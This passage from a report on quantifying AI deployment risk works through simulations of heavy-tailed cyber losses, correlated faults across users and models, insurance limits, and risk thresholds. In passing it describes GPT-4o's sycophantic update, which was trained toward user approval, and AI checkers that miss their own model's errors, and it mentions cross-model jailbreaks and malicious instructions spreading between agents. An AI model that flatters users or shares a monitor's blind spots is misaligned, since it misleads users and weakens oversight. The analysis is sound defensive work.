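- variance = 1,825 × 2 billion = 3.65 trillion
- standard deviation = √3.65 trillion ≈ $1.9 million

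Harm A therefore costs between $33 million and $40 million in about 95% of years. The same formula does not work for harm B, because the average squared loss is infinite when the tail index is below 2.

Monte Carlo simulation avoids the problem by generating many imaginary years and counting what happens in them:

1. Draw a number of attacks from the Poisson distribution with an average of 20.
2. For each attack, draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and set the loss to $1 million × u^(−1/1.2). This reproduces the Pareto distribution for harm B. If u is 0.5, the loss is $1.8 million, and if u is 0.0001, it is $2.2 billion.
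3. Add up the losses, then draw a total for harm A and add that too.
4. Repeat the first three steps 100,000 times.
5. For any amount, the share of simulated years above it is the exceedance probability.

If harms A and B are independent, the results are approximately:

| | Harm A | Harm B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean year | $36.5 million | $120 million | $156.5 million |
| Median year | $36.5 million | $68 million | $104 million |
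| Exceeded in 1 year in 20 | $40 million | $220 million | $260 million |
| Exceeded in 1 year in 100 | $41 million | $650 million | $690 million |
| Chance of more than $1 billion | practically zero | 0.56% | 0.59% |

A typical year costs a third less than the mean, and only about one year in six costs more than $156.5 million. A developer could therefore go several years without a loss above the mean and wrongly conclude that the estimate was too high.

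Harm A makes up almost a quarter of the expected harm but hardly affects the chance that losses pass $1 billion in a year. Nearly all of that chance comes from single attacks that cost more than $1 billion, and the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 0.50%. The remainder comes from years in which a slightly smaller attack and all the other losses together pass $1 billion. So a developer that wants to reduce the expected harm should work on both harms, but one that worries about ruinous years should concentrate on harm B.

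Simulation tends to underestimate the mean when losses have a heavy tail. A run of 100,000 simulated years would contain about 590 that cost more than $1 billion, enough to estimate their frequency to within a few per cent. But it would typically put the mean for harm B at around $112 million instead of $120 million, because most runs contain too few of the largest attacks. A run ten times as long would typically give only $115 million. It is better to calculate the mean directly and use the simulation for the rest.

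### When the steps share a cause

The simulation uses a fixed average of 20 attacks a year, which came from multiplying the chances of three steps: 20% for getting into a company, 25% for reaching valuable data and 40% for doing damage. If the experts estimated the last two chances for an average attacker, rather than for one who had completed the earlier steps, the product can be far too low.

A Bayesian network makes this kind of connection explicit. It is a diagram in which each node is an event or a condition, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. For harm B, an analyst could build one as follows:

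1. Draw a node for each of the three steps, and one for whether the attacker is skilled. Draw arrows from skill to all three steps.
2. Give the skill node a probability. Suppose that skilled groups make 20% of attempts.
3. For each step, fill in a table with the chance of success for skilled and for unskilled attackers.
4. Multiply along the chain for each type of attacker, then average the two results according to how common each type is.

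| | Skilled (20% of attempts) | Unskilled (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets in | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Reaches the data | 65% | 15% | 25% |
| Does damage | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| **All three** | **31.2%** | **0.45%** | **6.6%** |

The averages for the three steps are the same as before, but the chance of completing all three is 6.6% instead of 2%. That would mean 66 successful attacks a year. The chance is higher because the attackers who get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones, who are also good at the next two.

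An analyst can also use a network to reason from evidence back to causes. If a company discovers an intruder, the chance that the intruder is skilled rises from 20% to 60%, because skilled attackers account for 12 percentage points of the 20% overall chance that an attacker gets in. The chance that the attack will succeed is then 33%, whereas multiplying the average figures for the last two steps would give 10%.

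Murray and colleagues build their cybercrime models as Bayesian networks and use shared nodes of this kind where they can name the common cause. According to Jackson and colleagues, some simpler cyber models treat the factors as independent or only weakly related. The disadvantage of networks is that they need many estimates. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions can require 1,024 probabilities, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated answers to even a few dozen questions. An arrow is worth adding only where a shared cause could change the answer substantially, as skill does here.

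### Bad luck and ignorance

The table of yearly losses treats the tail index for harm B as known to be 1.2. In reality, cyber losses are compatible with several values. Suppose the analyst considers 1.2, 1.05 and 0.9 equally likely. The chance that a year includes at least one attack above a given size is then:

| Tail index | Above $100 million | Above $1 billion | Above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
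| 1.2 | 7.7% | 0.50% | 0.03% |
| 1.05 | 15% | 1.4% | 0.13% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 3.9% | 0.50% |
| **Average of the three** | **17%** | **1.9%** | **0.22%** |

Accounting for this uncertainty raises the estimated chance of a $1 billion attack from 0.5% to about 2%. Using only the middle value of 1.05 would give 1.4%, because the heaviest tail raises the average more than the lightest one lowers it. The effect grows with the size of the loss, and at $10 billion the average is about seven times the original figure.

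The expected harm becomes infinite, because a one-in-three chance of an infinite mean makes the overall mean infinite. If no attack can cost more than $1 trillion, the expected harm from harm B is about $290 million a year, more than twice the original $120 million, even though nothing about the assistant or the attackers has changed.

Better loss data could show whether the tail index is nearer 1.2 or 0.9, but research can't remove the variation between years. Even an analyst who knew every parameter exactly couldn't predict whether next year would bring a huge attack.

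An analyst can keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart by running one simulation inside another. The outer loop draws a set of parameters, such as a tail index of 1.05, and the inner loop simulates thousands of years with those parameters. Each pass through the outer loop produces one exceedance curve. Touzet and colleagues describe a six-level scale for treating uncertainty that the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell proposed in 1996. At the lowest level, the analyst only names a hazard. At the second-highest level, the analyst presents a single curve that mixes both kinds of uncertainty, and at the highest level, a family of curves.

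The first three rows of the table are such a family, and the last row is the mixture. Someone who has to decide now should use the last row, because it includes everything the analyst is unsure about. The other rows show how much could be gained by learning more. The estimate for a $1 billion attack could change by a factor of eight.

Murray and colleagues use only the outer loop. For each set of parameters, they calculate one average yearly harm and don't simulate individual years. Their 90% range for ransomware against smaller companies reached $1.75 billion, but because the range covers only averages, it doesn't give the chance that harm in a particular year will exceed that amount. They mention the inner loop as a possible extension and say they left it out to keep the model simple.

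Uncertain parameters can also depend on each other. Suppose harm B is equally likely to have 10 or 30 attacks a year, and its mean loss is equally likely to be $3 million or $9 million. The averages are still 20 attacks and $6 million.

| How the two parameters are related | Possible yearly averages | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $30 million, $90 million (twice as likely) or $270 million | $120 million |
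| Both high or both low | $30 million or $270 million | $150 million |
| One high when the other is low | $90 million | $90 million |

The middle row is the most plausible for AI misuse, since a more capable model would probably help criminals both attack more often and do more damage. The parameters then rise together, which is wrong-way risk. Treating them as independent understates the expected harm and halves the estimated chance of the worst case, from 50% to 25%.

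If the analyst can name the shared cause, they can add it to the network as another node. Otherwise, Touzet and colleagues suggest a copula, a function that leaves each parameter's distribution unchanged and specifies how strongly the parameters move together. Choosing the right copula is difficult without data. A simpler check is to calculate the result twice, once with the parameters independent and once with them rising together, and report both results.

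### What the model leaves out

In a Bayesian network, the leak term is the chance that the event happens by some route that isn't in the diagram. It is the counterpart of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. Murray and colleagues set their leak term to zero for simplicity, although they don't claim to have included every route.

Suppose each of the 1,000 attempts in harm B also has a 1% chance of succeeding by an unlisted route. The chance of success rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%, so about 30 attacks succeed each year instead of 20. With a tail index of 1.2, the expected harm for A and B together would rise to about $216 million. Nobody can measure a leak term directly, but zero is almost certainly too low. For common harms, the share of recent incidents that fit none of the scenarios is a rough guide. If a quarter of them don't fit, the true total is probably about a third higher than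 the estimate.

The model itself may also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability is only the probability if the calculation is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that a developer's analysis puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. There is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and in that case the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Then

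0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, so improving the original calculation from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would barely change the answer.

The argument matters mainly for very small probabilities. If the estimate had been a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion attack, a 1% chance that the true probability is 5% would raise it only to 0.545%.

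A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. Audits of spreadsheets in real use found errors in about 88% of them. Research on AI risk also contains errors, such as the sign error in the formula printed by Jones and colleagues.

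Ord and colleagues suggest checking the general theory, the specific model and the calculations for flaws. For harm B, the theory might be that large losses follow a power law, and the model might be that attacks are independent and the tail index is 1.2. An analyst who was 98% confident in the theory, 90% in the model and 95% in the calculations would have only an 84% chance of being right about all three.

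If an analysis puts the risk at 1 in a million and turns out to be flawed, the true risk is probably higher, because almost any other answer would be higher. When the estimate is moderate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

A harder problem is that the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed is itself a guess. If that probability were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be 1.1 in a million, and the correction would hardly matter. The formula therefore can't produce a reliable new estimate, but it does show that a developer who reports a risk of 1 in a million has to explain why its analysis is more trustworthy than most.

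The best remedy is a second analysis that could not fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose two independent analyses both give a risk of 1 in a million, and each has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. Both would be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases. If the risk in those cases is still 1 in 1,000, the total falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. The benefit would be much smaller if both teams relied on the same benchmark scores or got their estimates from the same AI model, because one error could mislead both.

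## When many users face the same fault at once

Harm C is the single fault that hits many users on the same morning. Suppose each of the assistant's 50 million users has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering it in a year, which makes an average of 5,000 harmed users a year. Each user's chance could be independent of everyone else's, or the harm could come from a faulty update that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year and harms a random 10% of users if it does.

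| | Independent harms | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm for each user | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 × 10% = 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected number harmed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Standard deviation | 71 | 158,000 |
| Typical year | 4,860 to 5,140 | none |
| Average over the worst 1% of years | 5,190 | 500,000 |
| Chance that 5 million people suffer harm | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A safety report that gives only the risk per user would be identical in both situations. Past experience wouldn't help much to tell them apart either, because a developer with the shared fault has a 99% chance of going ten years without a case.

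If each harmed user loses $1,000, harm C has an expected cost of $5 million a year, which raises the $156.5 million total for harms A and B by only 3%. But the shared fault adds a 0.1% chance each year of a $5 billion loss. Harm B has about a 0.07% chance each year of an attack that costs more than $5 billion, so the shared fault more than doubles the chance of losing at least that much in a year.

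### Why more users don't average the risk away

The difference between the two columns comes from correlation between users. Let X be 1 for a user who suffers harm and 0 for anyone else, and let p be the chance of harm. Each X has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of these variances plus the covariance of every pair of users. With n users there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and if each pair has correlation ρ, each covariance is ρp(1 − p). Adding everything up gives

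variance of the number harmed = n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For harm C, the shared fault harms any two particular users together with probability 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. Independent harms would do so only once in 100 million. The correlation is the difference between these two probabilities divided by p(1 − p):

ρ = (0.00001 − 0.00000001) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 0.1

The last bracket in the variance formula is then about 5 million. Its square root is about 2,235, and 71 × 2,235 gives the standard deviation of 158,000.

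Dividing the variance by n² gives the variance of the share of users harmed:

p(1 − p) × (1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

As n grows, 1/n shrinks towards zero, and what remains is ρp(1 − p), which doesn't depend on the number of users.

| Users | Expected number harmed | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | 2.2 (45% of the mean) | 158 (32 times the mean) |
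| 500,000 | 50 | 7.1 (14%) | 1,580 (32 times) |
| 5 million | 500 | 22 (4.5%) | 15,800 (32 times) |
| 50 million | 5,000 | 71 (1.4%) | 158,000 (32 times) |

With a correlation of 0.1, 50 million users average out the risk no better than ten independent users would. Even a correlation of one in a million would raise the standard deviation from 71 to about 500. An assessor could not measure so weak a correlation from incident records and has to look for shared causes instead.

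Even knowing the correlation exactly would not determine the worst case. Suppose there were a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of a fault that harms all 50 million users, and a separate 1 in 554 chance of one that harms 2.63 million. The mean, standard deviation and correlation would be the same as before, but the largest possible event would harm ten times as many users.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for AI agents that share a model. As the number of agents grows, the average harm per agent in the worst cases levels off above the expected harm. In their illustrative simulation, a firm with one agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover its losses in 99% of cases. With 256 independent agents, the reserve falls to $153 per agent, but with 256 agents on one shared model it falls only to $782. Nagaraj and Lee write that a fleet on one model gets no credit for diversification. That is too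 strong, since the reserve per agent still fell by about two thirds, though it remained 13 times the expected loss of $59.

### What the users share

The most direct common cause is a faulty update to the model. The best-documented case is OpenAI's withdrawal of an over-agreeable version of GPT-4o. OpenAI gives the timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI wrote that an over-agreeable model can raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour, but neither account estimates how many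 people this one harmed.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. The trial didn't reveal the fault, probably because it shared a weakness with the training. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the company's small-group trials also use those ratings, so a model that learns to please people will do well in them. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers looked good.

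A vulnerability in a shared product can also affect many users at once. Trout and colleagues cite a flaw that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce and could have leaked customers' records. They also list weaknesses that could affect many companies' models at the same time, such as jailbreaks that work on all of them. So far, researchers have demonstrated these weaknesses, but nobody has used one to cause a major loss. Rapid patching helps by giving attackers less time to use each flaw.

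Among agents that exchange messages, a fault can also spread. Nagaraj and Lee use a standard result about epidemics in networks. If each compromised agent passes a malicious instruction to β others on average, and β is below 1, the outbreak dies out. If β is above 1, it can reach a share S of all the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

Suppose that each agent is in contact with ten others and that the instruction takes hold in 20% of them. Then β is 2 and the outbreak can reach 80% of the agents. Cutting the 20% to 9% would lower β to 0.9 and prevent large outbreaks. Dividing the agents into ten groups that cannot contact each other would limit an outbreak from one starting point to 8% of all agents, although an attacker who started one in every group could still reach 80%.

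A provider outage harms people who rely on the system. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply more than 80% of deployments of general-purpose models, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. They consider the model providers' uptime record less proven than that of the large cloud companies. Most application developers keep a second provider ready, which limits the damage if that provider can handle the extra traffic and doesn't depend on the same cloud.

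Some shared causes involve no technical fault. A court ruling that makes developers liable for a certain kind of advice could create claims against thousands of companies at once. Withdrawing an old model can also change the risk for every business that built a product on it.

The failure of CrowdStrike's security software shows how a shared fault can disrupt many services at once. On July 19, 2024, the company sent its customers an update with new malware signatures, and Windows computers that received it began to crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*). Yet TechTarget reported that the failure halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies. Microsoft's explanation was that many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical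 services.

The 10% in harm C therefore doesn't fully describe the fault. If the affected users include hospital staff or companies whose agents make payments, the harm could be far greater than 5 million times the average. CrowdStrike's update also failed immediately and visibly, whereas OpenAI took about two days to recognise a change in its model's manner. A fault that makes advice slightly worse could last much longer.

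### When different models make the same mistake

Using models from several companies protects users only if the models fail on different occasions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, using several models will give less protection as the models improve.

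Part of this agreement arises because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so even unrelated models would choose it more often than chance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by checking how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the remaining agreement averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. This is a much weaker effect than the 60% figure suggests, but a correlation of 0.14 still adds considerable risk when there are many users or many models.

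For a group of models, the more important figure is how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlation between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Its prediction was accurate for two models but got worse as more were added, for the same reason that correlation alone didn't determine the worst case for harm C.

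A simple formula captures the effect. Suppose that a share π of problems defeats every model, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability a. Then the chance that all m models fail is

π + (1 − π) × a^m

The second term quickly approaches zero as m grows, but π remains. Chen's estimate rests on only 17 shared failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also come from a wrong answer key or a grading error, which would look the same as a mistake that all the models share.

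Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared failures, because they let weak models guess correctly. When Chen gave a group of models 79 science questions as multiple choice, essentially every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the same questions had no answer options, there were ten that every model got wrong. People who ask a chat assistant for advice don't usually supply answer options, so multiple-choice results probably make a group of models look safer than it is.

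Similar results have appeared in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that groups of three models sometimes all gave the same wrong medical answer, often with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's models shared confident errors, though its sample had only 46 questions.

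Shared errors can harm the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer picked one of the real language models at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of the difference is unfair exclusion. Still, if one model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model may do the same.

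Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests with a known right answer. It doesn't show how often two companies' models would become sycophantic in the same month or fail under the same new attack. An assessor can use it to reject an assumption of full independence, but not to set the correlation for harm C.

### Why insurers want independent losses

An insurer that covered the independent version of harm C would pay between $4.8 million and $5.2 million in nearly every year. It could charge each user a little over ten cents and keep a small reserve. With the shared fault, the insurer would usually pay nothing, but it would need $5 billion available to pay all its customers' claims in the year the fault occurred. If it held less, it could go bankrupt that year. If keeping that capital available costs 5% a year, the price rises to about $5 per user, or 50 times the expected loss.

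*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six traditional conditions for insuring a risk. Losses should occur by chance, be possible to estimate, be independent of each other and have a maximum size. The price should be acceptable to both sides, and the policyholder shouldn't cause the loss on purpose. A failure at a major model provider breaks the independence condition because every customer of that provider may claim at once. The total loss also has no clear maximum, since the number of customers keeps growing.

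The same study compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, as insurers described them publicly up to May 2026. Insurers had taken some public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They advertised cover in 53% of those, left it unclear in 28% and excluded the threat in 20%. The 53% is an upper limit, because the researchers relied mostly on marketing material rather than signed contracts. The count also gives equal weight to common and obscure threats. The same team's companion study found seven products that cover gradual decline in a model's performance, for which it had no recorded incidents, and three that cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

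| Threat | Public position of insurers in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| False statements by a model | eight products advertise cover |
| Copyright infringement | nine products advertise cover |
| Unapproved use of AI by employees | no product advertises cover, and several exclusions apply |
| Failure of a major model provider that hits many policyholders | no product covers the combined loss |

Some insurers expanded their cover for AI risks while others moved to exclude them. The insurance firm Armilla raised the limit on its AI liability policy to $25 million in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offered up to $50 million. In March 2026, HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. W.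 R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for several kinds of liability insurance, and AIG and others filed exclusions of their own.

By July 2026, Trout and colleagues had reported that insurers were managing the risk of simultaneous losses by excluding large outages at model providers and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The group recommends keeping the exclusion for now, but thinks cover for AI agents could reach billions by 2030 if insurers share data and build disaster models. Most of the people making this forecast would benefit from a larger market. For the $5 billion fault in harm C, a $50 million policy would pay 1% of the loss if no exclusion applied.

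### When pooling makes the risk worse

Diversification can also fail without a shared fault. If losses have an infinite mean, pooling them can increase each member's risk even when every loss is independent.

Suppose that n companies each face one Pareto loss with the same minimum m and tail index α, and agree to split the total equally. With a heavy tail, the total usually becomes enormous because one loss is enormous, not because many are fairly large. For a company's share to exceed a large amount x, some loss therefore has to exceed about n times x. There are n companies that could suffer it, so

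P(share > x) ≈ n × (m ÷ (n × x))^α = n^(1 − α) × P(one loss > x)

The factor n^(1 − α) shows how pooling changes the chance that a company pays a very large amount. For a pool of 100 companies:

| Tail index | Change in the chance of a very large payment |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | falls by 60% |
| 1 | roughly unchanged |
| 0.9 | rises by 58% |
| 0.74 | rises to 3.3 times |

The last row uses the index that Henderson and colleagues estimated for the number of victims in large cyber events. Pooling divides the loss from each disaster by 100 but exposes every member to 100 possible disasters. When the index is below 1, a loss 100 times as large is less than 100 times as rare, so the extra exposure outweighs the benefit of sharing the loss.

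The result depends on three conditions: the losses are independent, they all have the same index below 1, and they have no maximum. Real losses always have a maximum, and the usual reply relies on this. If an insurer caps the payment per claim, the average payment is finite and pooling works again. For harm B with an index of 0.9 and a $50 million cap, the average payment would be about $5.8 million per attack, and only 3% of attacks would exceed the cap.

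A policy limit does make the risk insurable, but it leaves most of the harm uninsured. If no attack can cost more than $1 trillion, the average loss at this index is around $30 million, so the policy covers about a fifth of it and victims bear the rest. A very high limit would cover more of the harm, but the insurer would then need an unrealistically large number of policies for its losses to average out.

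Limits on individual claims also do little about a shared fault. If 1,000 companies each hold a $50 million policy and the same update harms all of them, the insurers could owe $50 billion. They need a limit on the total for one event, and then someone else has to cover the amount above it. For harm C, the layers might look like this:

| Part of the $5 billion loss | Who pays | Expected cost per year |
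|---|---|---|
| first $50 million | the developer | $50,000 |
| next $950 million | a pool of insurers or AI companies | $950,000 |
| last $4 billion | the government | $4 million |

Leung and colleagues expect such arrangements to develop gradually. Some model providers already promise in their contracts to cover certain customer losses, and mutual pools might come next. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, need a measurable trigger. A trigger based on the length of an outage would be easy to measure, but the payout might not match the losses. A government backstop has the greatest capacity, and US terrorism insurance provides a precedent. But in the table, taxpayers would carry 80% of the expected cost. If the developer paid nothing for that protection, it would have less reason to prevent the fault, so Leung and colleagues want policyholders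 and insurers to keep a share of the losses.

None of these arrangements reduces the harm, so an assessor who estimates harm to society should count the full $5 billion, whoever pays it. The lack of affordable insurance is evidence that a loss may be large and affect many users at once, but it doesn't show how probable that loss is.

### Testing an estimate for shared faults

One test is to write a stress scenario and put numbers on it. Trout and colleagues want each scenario to define the event, explain how it spreads, and estimate the probable maximum loss and the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. For harm C, the assessor could start from the GPT-4o timeline, in which about four days passed between the end of the release and the end of the rollback. The example assistant handles 2 billion messages in that time, so harming 5 million users would take one harmful message in 400. People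 would probably notice bad advice at that rate sooner. The 10% figure is more plausible for a leak of private conversations, or for agents that all delete files on the same morning.

The scenario should also include failures in the response to the fault. A backup provider might run on the same cloud, or the fault might disable the tool the developer needs for the rollback. The assessor can find such links by listing the model, cloud, software tools and data sources behind each part of the service and marking every item that appears more than once.

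Another test is to look for products of probabilities that assume independence and add a common-cause term to each one. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets past all three. If one in 1,000 defeats all of them for the same reason, the formula with π gives a combined failure rate of about one in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

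The term for harm C is the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a faulty update, and a track record could hardly establish a number that low. Suppose the developer releases 50 updates a year and the last 200 caused no mass harm. By the rule of three, the chance per update could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean a 53% chance of at least one such fault in a year. To show that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 150,000 clean updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year when it withdrew the sycophantic one. Most faulty updates will do far less damage than harm C, but a developer who claims 1 in 1,000 should explain which safeguards make such severe faults so much rarer.

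Assessors can also measure whether two parts of a system fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio for an AI that checks another AI's work:

ratio = share of the first model's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of errors from other sources that it misses

A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the harmful replies that testers planted but 20% of those the assistant writes itself, for a ratio of 4. If the assistant writes 50,000 harmful replies a day, we would estimate from the planted replies that 2,500 reach users, but 10,000 do. The planted replies have to be about as difficult as the assistant's own, or the ratio will measure difficulty instead of shared blind spots. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet directly measured whether AI systems that write, defend and test software all fail together.

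If the shared faults look too dangerous, the developer can divide users among different models. Suppose ten models each serve 5 million users, and each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a fault that harms 10% of its users.

| Arrangement | Expected number harmed | Standard deviation | Chance that 5 million suffer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5,000 | 158,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten models with independent faults | 5,000 | 50,000 | practically zero |
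| Ten models, with a tenth of faults shared by all | 5,000 | 69,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Diversity doesn't reduce the expected harm. It replaces a rare large disaster with smaller ones that are about ten times as frequent, each harming 500,000 people. It also costs more, because the developer has to test and maintain ten models. If the nine additional models are less safe than the original, expected harm rises. If their fault rate were twice the original's, the expected harm would be 9,500 people a year.

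Having several models vote on each answer has a similar drawback. Chen tested 455 groups of three models and found that on hard questions, majority voting was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Chen also found that combining different models of similar quality beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points, a small gain for the price of several models.

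Choosing models by company name is a weak way to get diversity. Tieman and Markou measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing their answers together. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, though the link was clear on only four of the ten benchmarks. Ghanem points out that models from different companies often learn from the same public data. Checks that don't use a language model avoid this problem for the failures they cover. For example, a fixed payment limit of $500 stops an agent from sending $5,000, whichever model it runs on.

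## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

With harm C included, the example assistant has an expected harm of $161.5 million a year. To decide whether to release it, the developer also needs a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and size of harm that a decision-maker will accept. Whether the assistant passes can depend on the form of the limit.

### Four forms of limit

The simplest criterion is a limit on expected harm. If the limit were $200 million a year, the assistant would pass. This criterion lets an assessor add up unrelated harms, but it permits a disaster of any size if it is rare enough to keep expected harm below the limit.

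A limit on exceedance probability caps the chance that harm will exceed a stated amount, for example "less than a 1% yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion". Such a limit doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds that amount, so a loss of $1.1 billion counts the same as one of $1 trillion.

Engineers who deal with fatal accidents often use an F/N curve to set such a limit for every size of accident. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people. A regulator draws a limit line, and an installation passes if its curve stays below the line everywhere. A Dutch guideline for chemical sites allows an accident with 10 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more deaths at most once in 10 million years, so accidents must become a hundred times rarer for each tenfold increase in deaths. Past epidemics, with their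 tail index of about 0.6, become only about four times rarer for the same increase, so a curve with that tail would cross the Dutch line at some size no matter how low it started.

Bank regulators limit expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. For the assistant, this could be the average loss over the worst 1% of years. Unlike a single exceedance limit, a limit on this average depends on how bad those years are.

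For harm B, the measures behind these limits come out as follows:

| Measure | Tail index 1.2 | Tail index 1.05 | Tail index 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $120 million | $420 million | infinite |
| Average over the worst 1% of years | $3.5 billion | $29 billion | infinite |
| Yearly chance of an attack above $1 billion | 0.50% | 1.4% | 3.9% |

When the mean loss is infinite, so is the average over the worst cases. The assistant would fail a limit on either whatever the developer did, because even halving the number of attacks leaves both infinite. Limits on exceedance probabilities, the chances of losses above given amounts, still work, and so does an F/N curve, which plots those probabilities. At a tail index of 0.9, halving the number of attacks lowers the chance of an attack causing more than $1 billion in losses from 3.9% to 2%.

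Capping losses makes both averages finite, but their values again depend on the cap. At an index of 0.9, the average over the worst 1% of years is about $30 billion with a cap of $1 trillion and $48 billion with a cap of $10 trillion. For heavy-tailed harms, a few exceedance limits at different sizes are therefore better than any average.

### How a limit should treat uncertainty

Harm B meets the 1% limit for attacks above $1 billion only if the tail index is above about 1.10, so it does at 1.2 but not at 1.05. The standard error of an index estimated from the losses in n attacks is roughly the index divided by √n. Even if the estimate were exactly 1.2, the developer would need about 390 attacks, or 20 years of data, to show with 95% confidence that the true index is above 1.10.

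A limit that gives only a percentage and an amount therefore leaves the result to whoever picks the index. It also has to specify what to do when several values are plausible. Suppose again that 1.2, 1.05 and 0.9 are equally likely:

| Rule for uncertainty | Chance of an attack above $1 billion | Result | Attacks a year that would just pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| use the most favourable index | 0.5% | pass | 40 |
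| use the middle index | 1.4% | fail | 14 |
| average over all three | 1.9% | fail | 10 |
| use the least favourable index | 3.9% | fail | 5 |

Averaging seems the best default because it counts the heavy tail without treating it as certain, and it gives the developer a reason to collect better evidence. If the other two values stay equally likely, the assistant would pass once the evidence justified 77% confidence in an index of 1.2. Using the least favourable value would make the result depend on which values the analyst included. Adding 0.8 to the list, for example, would make the limit much stricter.

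The result can also depend on whether the limit applies to absolute risk or to marginal risk, meaning the risk the assistant adds to a world without it. With no AI, there would be 10 attacks a year and, on the averaged figures, a 0.98% chance of one above $1 billion. The assistant adds 0.96 percentage points, bringing the total to about 1.94%. It is therefore just within a 1% limit on marginal risk but over a 1% limit on absolute risk.

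### Limits in other industries

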